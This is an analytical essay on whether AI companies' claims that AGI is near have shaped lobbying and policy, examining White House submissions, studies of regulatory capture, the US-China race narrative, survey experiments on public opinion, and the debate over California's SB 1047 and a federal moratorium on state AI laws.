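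Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, warned the White House against "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". It wanted the government to punish people who use AI to do harm rather than restrict developers in advance. This argument is stronger if dangerous general AI is far off. Anthropic expected powerful AI within about two years and asked for mandatory tests. Two submissions can't establish a pattern, but these two are the opposite of what we would expect if the critics were right.

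Carvão and colleagues describe 463 responses from members of the public that made no detailed recommendations but strongly opposed the direction of AI development. Many dismissed AI as overhyped. The filter for unserious responses also removed one that called AI a "huckster scam". That comment proposed no policy, but it was a direct response to the industry's claims.

Carvão and colleagues first compared labels from two language models, which agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on worldviews about 85% of the time. They then used the cheaper model for the full set. This agreement shows that the instructions were fairly clear, but both models could be wrong in the same way. The instructions list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase but also say to label talk of a global AI race as national security. The totals therefore can't show how often companies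 used China as an argument against regulation.

None of the six labels concerns AGI, either. The instructions classed every trade association as civil society, including those of the technology industry, so the contrast between industry and civil society depends mainly on the 45 responses that Carvão and colleagues read themselves. Carvão is a former IBM executive who invests in start-ups, and the paper has not gone through formal review.

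### The evidence that companies supply

One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal dockets, the files that agencies open when they propose a rule or ask for information. They gathered 13,698 comments and kept 2,664, mainly by removing those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. In a test set, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations that the researchers had marked by hand, depending on the kind of citation.

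In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory.

Companies may not need to cite sources, however. A regulator might accept a frontier developer's account of its own model because nobody else has the information. Companies may also leave the formal work to their trade associations, as Tran and colleagues suggest. The associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

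They also examined how often organisations cited themselves. In their table, 15.6% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40.3% for universities, so the statement in their discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research is wrong. Businesses do stand out in that 64% of their self-citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, but that percentage comes from only 117 citations.

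The "honest brokers" of the title are mostly civil society groups, which Tran and colleagues call by that name because they drew on every kind of source. In the scheme the paper borrows, an honest broker gives officials evidence that widens their options, while an issue advocate gives them evidence for one option. Variety of sources is a poor test of whether a group is an honest broker, because a campaign group can cite court rulings, journal articles and news reports that all support the same position. Tran and colleagues also didn't record what policy a comment favoured or why it cited a source.

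Their findings concern lobbying, not AGI. They used "Artificial General Intelligence" as one of eight search terms for finding dockets, but they didn't count how many comments mentioned it. Their collection draws on the federal site that published the Action Plan responses, so it probably overlaps with the one Carvão and colleagues used, and the two studies are not fully independent.

It is also hard to tell what effect a comment had. Tran and colleagues cite work by Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups and then rejected their requests. But Susan Webb Yackee and other political scientists have found that businesses disproportionately influence final rules. None of this research concerns AGI claims, but it gives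 reason not to assume that an argument succeeded just because an agency acknowledged it.

Much of the industry's influence doesn't pass through comments. Tran and colleagues think companies have an enormous advantage over other groups in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, uses interviews to study regulatory capture, since interviews can cover meetings that leave no public text. Tran and colleagues cite it for the point that regulators depend on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. This dependence could give weight to a company's forecast of AGI, since an official in a meeting has no easy way to check it. But interviews record what people believe about influence, and an expert who never worked at a company can only infer why it lobbied.

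### The race with China

Companies were warning lawmakers about China years before ChatGPT. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced these warnings in their paper *When the Chips Are Down*, and one of the four presented the argument in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws its history from speeches, advertisements, policy documents and government contracts. It shows who used the race narrative and when, but doesn't measure how much of the industry's lobbying relied on it.

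In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of what is now Meta, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. He argued against regulation on grounds unrelated to AGI, warning that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors".

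Companies that sold AI to the military used the same theme to ask for spending. In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement with the words "America Must Win the AI War". Wang, who now runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022.

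AGI became important to the narrative under President Biden. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that America had to keep advanced chips from China. But the first sweeping export controls came a month before ChatGPT's release, so they can't have been a reaction to it. Transformer points instead to the earlier careers of the officials involved, one of whom had researched threats to human survival at Oxford.

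Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, as Krishnan's remark about GPT-5 showed. They defined victory as "diffusion", or getting as much of the world as possible to use American technology. That goal gives less reason to withhold chips, and Nvidia, which sells them, called export controls "misguided". The administration also wanted to remove regulatory barriers at home and discourage state AI laws. The officials who believed AGI was near thus restricted American companies' exports, while those who doubted it wanted fewer rules. But the two administrations differed in many other ways, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI seven months before Krishnan's remark, so the doubts about AGI may have followed the policy rather than caused it.

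Recent lobbying against state AI laws has relied on arguments about competition with China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive argued that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates who share a "pro-AI agenda". The fund also opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman later suggested that OpenAI had built AGI, but the fund's stated case was about rivalry with China.

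Politicians of both parties also describe AI as a contest with China. Abiri quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said that "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A company that wants lighter regulation does not need to persuade these lawmakers that there is a race.

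*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

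The best evidence for this is in China's own plans. Its main national strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that aims to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

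However, public plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Even if the narrative is wrong about China, the Americans who repeat it may believe it.

Transformer discloses a connection to this history. Its main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also gave $30 million to OpenAI and supported two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The article is critical of that policy, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened its coverage.

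### Three submissions from March 2025

The responses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent to the White House show how their forecasts relate to their requests. The table lists what each company said on four subjects. The date for Anthropic is the estimate it gave the White House that month, and the other entries come from passages that Carvão and colleagues and Transformer quote or describe. "Not quoted" means neither source reports a position, though the company may have stated one.

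| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AGI will arrive | Not quoted | Late 2026 or early 2027, for "powerful AI" | Not quoted |
| State law | Federal preemption | Not quoted | Federal preemption of laws affecting frontier models |
| Copyright | Fewer restrictions on training data | Not quoted | Not quoted |
| Testing | Not quoted | Compulsory if there is evidence of critical national security risks | Supports published model documentation, with rules in proportion to risk |
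| Main reason given | Innovation and beating China | National security | Avoiding delay to AI development |

OpenAI wrote that a "patchwork of regulations" risked "bogging down innovation" and undermining American leadership. Altman had announced two months earlier that the company knew how to build AGI, but OpenAI's quoted argument for preemption cites China instead. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of the country and finds one in every policy proposal, including requests as different as more data centres, wider government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

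Google argued that a fragmented set of rules "would slow the development of AI". On the content of regulation, it pointed out that autocorrect doesn't carry the same risks as software in an emergency room. This argument is based on existing products and doesn't depend on AGI being near. It may be stronger if AGI is far off, because a single system that could do most jobs would be harder to regulate one use at a time.

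Of the three companies, only Anthropic had a date in the table, and it asked for the most government involvement. Besides compulsory tests, it wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, and to tighten controls on chip exports. Its forecast makes these requests urgent, since a government that expects powerful AI within two years has little time to build up the staff to test it. But Anthropic's condition for compulsory testing was evidence of danger, whenever it appeared.

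Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic supported its call for investment in energy and computing by projecting that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of electrical power by 2027. Carvão and colleagues found that almost all large technology companies asked for such investment. Anthropic could therefore use near-term forecasts to ask both for rules and for help that would benefit it. Export controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors as well as protect national security.

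None of the quoted passages gives the nearness of AGI as a reason for overriding state law. Carvão and colleagues chose the passages to illustrate worldviews, so a search of the full submissions for AGI might turn up a closer link between the two. The quoted passages more clearly link requests for fewer rules to the claim that rules would help China.

### Why texts don't reveal motives

Companies send submissions to the government to persuade it, but the text doesn't show whether a company believes its own argument or wants the policy for the reason it gives. OpenAI might ask the White House for looser copyright rules because it fears China, because authors are suing it, or for both reasons, and its wording could be the same in each case.

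Organizations also write their submissions to suit the reader. The White House asked for comments after an executive order that called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so a company that wanted something from the administration had good reason to describe its request as a way to keep America ahead. OpenAI's 30 mentions of China may therefore reflect what it thought officials wanted to read as much as its own views. Civil society groups adapt to their readers too, which is one reason to be careful about treating any submission as evidence of what its author believes.

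To show even a correlation between AGI claims and requests for lighter regulation, a researcher would have to compare companies that make the claim with companies that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of the 16 large companies wrote that AGI was near, and that five of those six asked for federal preemption, against seven of the other ten. The shares would be 83% and 70%. If just one of those five had left out its request, the shares would be 67% and 70%, and the apparent connection would be gone. None of these researchers made such a comparison, and a convincing one would need many more companies.

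One story in these studies includes a judgement about motive from someone who heard the claim in person. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is better evidence than a transcript, because the official had some means of checking the claim. But it is still one person's inference about what Altman thought, and he was asking for money, not lighter regulation.

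Comparing what the same person told different audiences could also help. Two years before Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors, he jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. The contrast suggests that he adjusted the view of China he presented to suit his audience, but he may have changed his mind. To tell which, a researcher would need statements made to different audiences in the same month.

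## Experiments on what the claims do to public opinion

Submissions and transcripts show what companies told lawmakers, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Ordinary polls don't show that either. If a poll found that people who expect AGI soon support regulation more, the expectation might have increased their support, or a general unease about technology might have produced both views.

A survey experiment can separate these explanations. Researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, which makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and earlier opinions. Each group reads a different text, except for a control group that usually reads nothing and serves as the comparison. Everyone then answers the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. This method can measure a claim's effect even when nobody can establish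 why it was first made.

### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the closest thing to an experiment on imminence claims. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group read a different date for this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no forecast. Respondents then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how worried they were about losing work and whether they supported policies such as job retraining, a universal basic income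 and limits on automation.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, so an early date should feel more threatening. But shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the three policies. Readers in the three forecast groups combined were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more likely to support the policies.

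UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast, of the three, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that respondents may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. Another possibility is that the 2026 forecast told many respondents nothing new. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023 surveys by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, the median American expected AI to have "general intelligence" within two years. Both explanations could hold if people expected such AI soon but didn't expect to lose their jobs to it.

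The result for 2060 is also weaker than it sounds, because one forecast can be statistically significant while another narrowly misses the threshold, even if the two worried people almost equally. The abstract is a better guide than the university's account, which begins with the claim that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. That claim doesn't fit the abstract or the account's own later description.

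UC Merced calls the combined increase in worry modest. The study found no effect on policy views, but its sample was too small to rule out a small one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that split opinion evenly, two groups would then have to differ by nearly six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have failed to detect a three-point shift. A shift of that size might matter in a close vote, though it is far smaller than one would expect if talk of AGI transformed public views on regulation.

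The result offers little evidence for either the critics' view that claims of AGI being near weaken public support for regulation or the campaigners' hope that such claims will strengthen it. It fits best with the view that beliefs about AGI hardly affect opinions on policy. But the forecasts barely changed people's expectations of when job losses would happen, so the experiment can't show much about how those expectations affect policy opinions. The policies also concerned employment. Someone whose view of basic income didn't change might still want the government to test frontier models, and Menon and Zhang's abstract mentions no policy of that kind.

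### Warnings of catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people that tested the charge that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 recruited another 4,800 Americans in June.

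Hoes and Gilardi gave each treatment group five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in topic but not in tone.

Respondents rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the change in ratings among people who read headlines about catastrophe. The number in parentheses is a p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

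| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

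The numbers for present harms would be negative if warnings of catastrophe distracted people from those harms, but only one is. In Study 1, the warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms too. In every group of Study 3, respondents thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

Study 2 was the exception. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance. Study 3 had a larger sample and found nothing similar, which is good reason to suspect a fluke. But half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so there could be a real effect in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is fairer than the flat denial in the article's title.

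The experiments concern individual worry, but the attention argument is also about how lawmakers divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as human, takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on funding and regulatory attention an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

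The evidence about institutions is observational. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms as interest in existential risk grew, and that attention to current harms had in some cases grown too. This counts against the strongest version of the charge, that interest in existential risk displaced attention to current harms. Attention to current harms might still have grown faster without the warnings, and neither Grunewald's analysis nor the three experiments could detect that. An experiment on editors or committee staff, who do have to choose between subjects, would be a better test.

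### Support for regulation before anyone mentions AGI

People already favoured AI regulation before most of the 2026 claims that AGI had arrived. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The overall average was 5.28. Country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

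Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to find out which kind of regulation people wanted. Respondents saw two imaginary proposals side by side and picked one. The researchers varied several features at random, so they could work out how much each feature affected the choice without asking respondents which ones mattered to them. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge of writing the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

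People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government to company rule-making and international to national rules, but these preferences were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety appeared in every country, though in China it fell just short of statistical significance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

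Support for regulation was higher among older, better-educated and richer people, those who knew more about AI and those who thought it a high risk. Left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference. People who thought AI was risky also more strongly preferred safety over innovation. These are correlations, because knowledge and worry were not randomly assigned. Menon and Zhang's respondents became more worried about unemployment without wanting more policies to deal with it, so a frightening claim about AGI may not raise support for rules even if it raises perceived risk.

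The proposals didn't mention AGI or any date. All were forms of regulation, so the choices don't show how many people would have preferred no new rules. The separate question on whether AI needs regulating is a better measure of that, and other surveys have had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, while 8% think it has done too much.

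### Beating China

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes an early experiment on the race narrative. One group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official. Another read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

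The messages did little to change people's views, except for the warning with Musk's words, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had no comparable effect, but everyone, including the control group, had first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", so the experiment could measure only what the extra argument added. The experiment did not address domestic regulation.

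Recent polls come closer to that subject, although they measure agreement and not the effect of a message. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% considered it important, compared with 34% of Democrats. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports broader agreement, and found that people who knew AI applications better cared more about leadership.

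People who make the race argument need more than this, because they want voters to value a lead in AI above rules on it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey that made people choose between the two. Most preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. A poll reported by Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* found a similar preference. A coalition of artists' organisations that campaigns on AI commissioned that poll, so its questions deserve some suspicion.

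The same caution applies to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), because Toscano and Stone's employer, the Institute for Family Studies, had campaigned against preemption. They showed quotations to almost 6,200 Americans and asked whether they agreed. For David Sacks's call to "do everything we can to help our companies win", partly by removing red tape, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Most of the rest presumably had no firm view. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation had less support, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing, while 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against "the working man". The quotations were shown without names, so the survey doesn't show how Republicans would react to Sacks's statement if they knew it came from a White House adviser they trusted.

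Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment. They told each respondent about a congressional candidate, varying the candidate's party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Respondents were more likely to say they would vote for candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. Republican-aligned voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked them. Toscano and Stone advise some scepticism about people's predictions of their own votes. This experiment comes closest to the political fight over preempting state AI laws, but it presented the policy without any arguments about AGI or China in its favour.

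### Arrival claims and messages to lawmakers

Searches found no experiment in which people read that AGI has arrived. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. One group could read a plain description of what GPT-6 Astra can do, a second could read the same description plus Brockman's statement that he thinks "we're there", and a control group could read nothing. All three would answer questions about compulsory testing and state laws. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the claim from the effect of news about a powerful product. Until someone runs this experiment, nobody knows whether an arrival claim makes people want rules urgently, makes them think it is too late for rules, or doesn't change their views.

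No experiment testing AGI claims on officials turned up either, but Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested other messages about AI on lawmakers. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some, as a control, only described the think tank. The emails presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff recorded which offices clicked on links and which signed up for or attended a webinar.

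In emails to legislators, stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control and expert information raised it by 28%, and the researchers regard the two as equally effective. Legislators responded as well to emails about ethics as to those about competition. According to The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

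This is some evidence against the claim by Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, quoted in Transformer, that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But the experiment covered state offices rather than Congress, and a click, probably often by staff, shows that someone in the office was interested, not that the legislator agreed. The experiment also appeared in July 2023, so it measured attention when lawmakers had heard far less about AI. Still, its result suggests that vivid claims, which include forecasts of AGI, can reach lawmakers without better evidence behind them. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which would matter if companies took such forecasts to states considering their first AI bills.

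### Why the results may not carry over to law

Much has changed since the main experiments. Menon and Zhang's respondents answered in March 2024, when the forecast for 2026 was still two years from its date and no executive at OpenAI or Nvidia had yet said that AGI had arrived. Workers now seem to take the threat to their jobs seriously. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. People who already expect disruption might find an early date more believable than respondents did in 2024, or learn even less from it.

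Party loyalties may also change the results. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. If party leaders take opposite sides on AI, voters may start to judge a claim about AGI by who is making it, an effect that experiments with anonymous experts or invented headlines can't measure.

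Respondents in these studies also saw the message only once and answered immediately. Real audiences hear about AGI for months, from people who disagree with one another. Repetition might strengthen an effect too small to detect after one reading, and counterarguments might cancel an effect that a survey did detect. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they couldn't track how people's views changed over time. Control groups have already heard some of the claims outside the survey, which makes the measured effect of hearing another one smaller.

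Public opinion can also have little influence on legislation when voters care more about other issues. In May 2026 Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reported that AI was not among the twenty issues Americans considered most important, although a January survey had found it rising in importance faster than any other. Legislators can disappoint the 65% who want more regulation if few of them will base their votes on it.

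Lawmakers may not share the public's priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the first group, and the preference for government over company rule-making was 8.6 points larger. Members of Congress mostly belong to the first group. An argument that rules would slow American companies might therefore persuade them more easily than it would persuade their voters, and companies could win that argument in Washington without changing public opinion.

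## Laws opposed: what was said about AGI in the fights of 2024 to 2026

Opponents of AI regulation stopped bills in California and Utah between 2024 and 2026. They lost a Senate vote by 99 to 1, but five months later President Trump signed an executive order that pursued much of what they had wanted. They gave officials their reasons in each fight, usually in a letter, a memo or public testimony, and very few argued that AGI was near. In California, the people who based their arguments on a predicted date for AGI were mostly supporters of the bill.

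### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under the version in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer's main duties before training such a model would have been to build the ability to shut it down completely and to write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. The developer could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

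The bill defined critical harm by its scale and cause. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also covered damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. None of these categories depends on AGI, so showing that AGI was decades away would not have rebutted the case for the bill.

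Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint. Fortune (2024) lists Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the bill's critics. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

Several opponents argued that the danger was remote. NetChoice (2024), a trade group for internet companies, and seven other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wrote that nobody had used a large general model to cause mass casualties. They also quoted research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat.

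That research bears mainly on the fear of a model acting by itself. It does little to address the fear about weapons, because a model that learned dangerous chemistry during training could pass it on without learning anything more. The lack of past cases is a fairer point, but GPT-4 had been on the market for only seventeen months, a short time to look for rare disasters.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored the present harms of misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Other members of California's delegation in Congress made a similar complaint (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024).

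Critics of AGI hype say that companies want lawmakers to think about future catastrophe so that they neglect present harms. In California, however, Lofgren cited present harms to oppose a bill about future catastrophe, and OpenAI told Wiener that it shared Lofgren's concerns about the bill.

Lofgren's better objection was that the bill tied liability to testing guidance that did not exist. Nobody yet had standard evaluations for determining with confidence whether a model might cause critical harm. Someone who expected AGI within two years could have agreed with this objection.

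LeCun came closest to arguing against SB 1047 from a timeline. VentureBeat reports that he attacked the bill's supporters a day after Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow Turing Award winner, endorsed an open letter in its favour from more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. LeCun wrote that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he blamed on their inexperience, their naïveté about "how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and their "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which disliked the bill. But he had dismissed warnings of a threat to humanity before, according to TechSpot, so he probably didn't adopt his view in order to defeat SB 1047.

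Supporters of the bill argued that the danger was near. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that serious misuse of AI might be possible "in as little as 1-3 years" and that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in their *Letter to CA state leadership* that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They also argued that if these risks were science fiction, as investors had claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. But a company pays for auditors and lawyers whether or not the catastrophe is possible, so it has a reason to object to a precaution it considers useless.

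In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would burden start-ups, expose their founders to criminal liability, discourage anyone from publishing open models and unlawfully interfere with interstate commerce. The firm added that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", which made this "the worst time" for new burdens. None of the objections in the letter's opening summary is about when AGI will arrive.

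The firm did argue from the speed of progress, but only narrowly. It reported that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1 times a year, and predicted that a fixed threshold would soon catch many start-ups. It then counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. But in the bill that threshold applied only to fine-tuning (further training) a model the bill already covered. The threshold for newly trained models was 10^26, more than three times as high, so the count doesn't show that the bill covered any of the three.

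OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI, but the letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to Wiener on August 21 mentioned AGI only once, as the goal for which the company was founded. In it, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and a federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right. Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, but not to the protocols themselves. He also did not call the harms speculative, since his case for federal control depended on their being serious enough to be matters of national security.

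Kwon compared AI with the telephone and the internet. The next month, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, Altman published his "few thousand days" forecast of superintelligence. The contrast only weakly supports the theory of deep hype, because Kwon used the comparison to make a point about who regulates these technologies, and someone who expected superintelligence within ten years could make the same point.

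In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told California's leaders that OpenAI was racing to build AGI, which would be "the most powerful technology ever invented", while opposing requirements that it had largely accepted as voluntary commitments. They said that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. OpenAI could answer that it had asked for federal regulation all along, but the three federal bills that Kwon said it supported would, by his descriptions, have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and funded AI education, none of which places a duty on developers.

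On September 29, Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill for reasons that only partly matched the opponents' letters. He objected that it chose which models to regulate by cost and computing power instead of by risk. It would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, he wrote, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He thought the bill left out models that mattered, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had complained that it would cover too many.

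In his veto message, Newsom rejected the argument that the risks were too remote to regulate. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". His demand for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" is closer to Lofgren's complaint about immature testing. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he may have had reasons he didn't list. But the reasons he gave did not depend on how near AGI was.

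### The ten-year moratorium

The following spring, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large tax and spending bill. It would have blocked state rules on AI generally, while SB 1047 had addressed only frontier models. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, MeriTalk reported. Members were also voting on taxes and spending, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of the moratorium.

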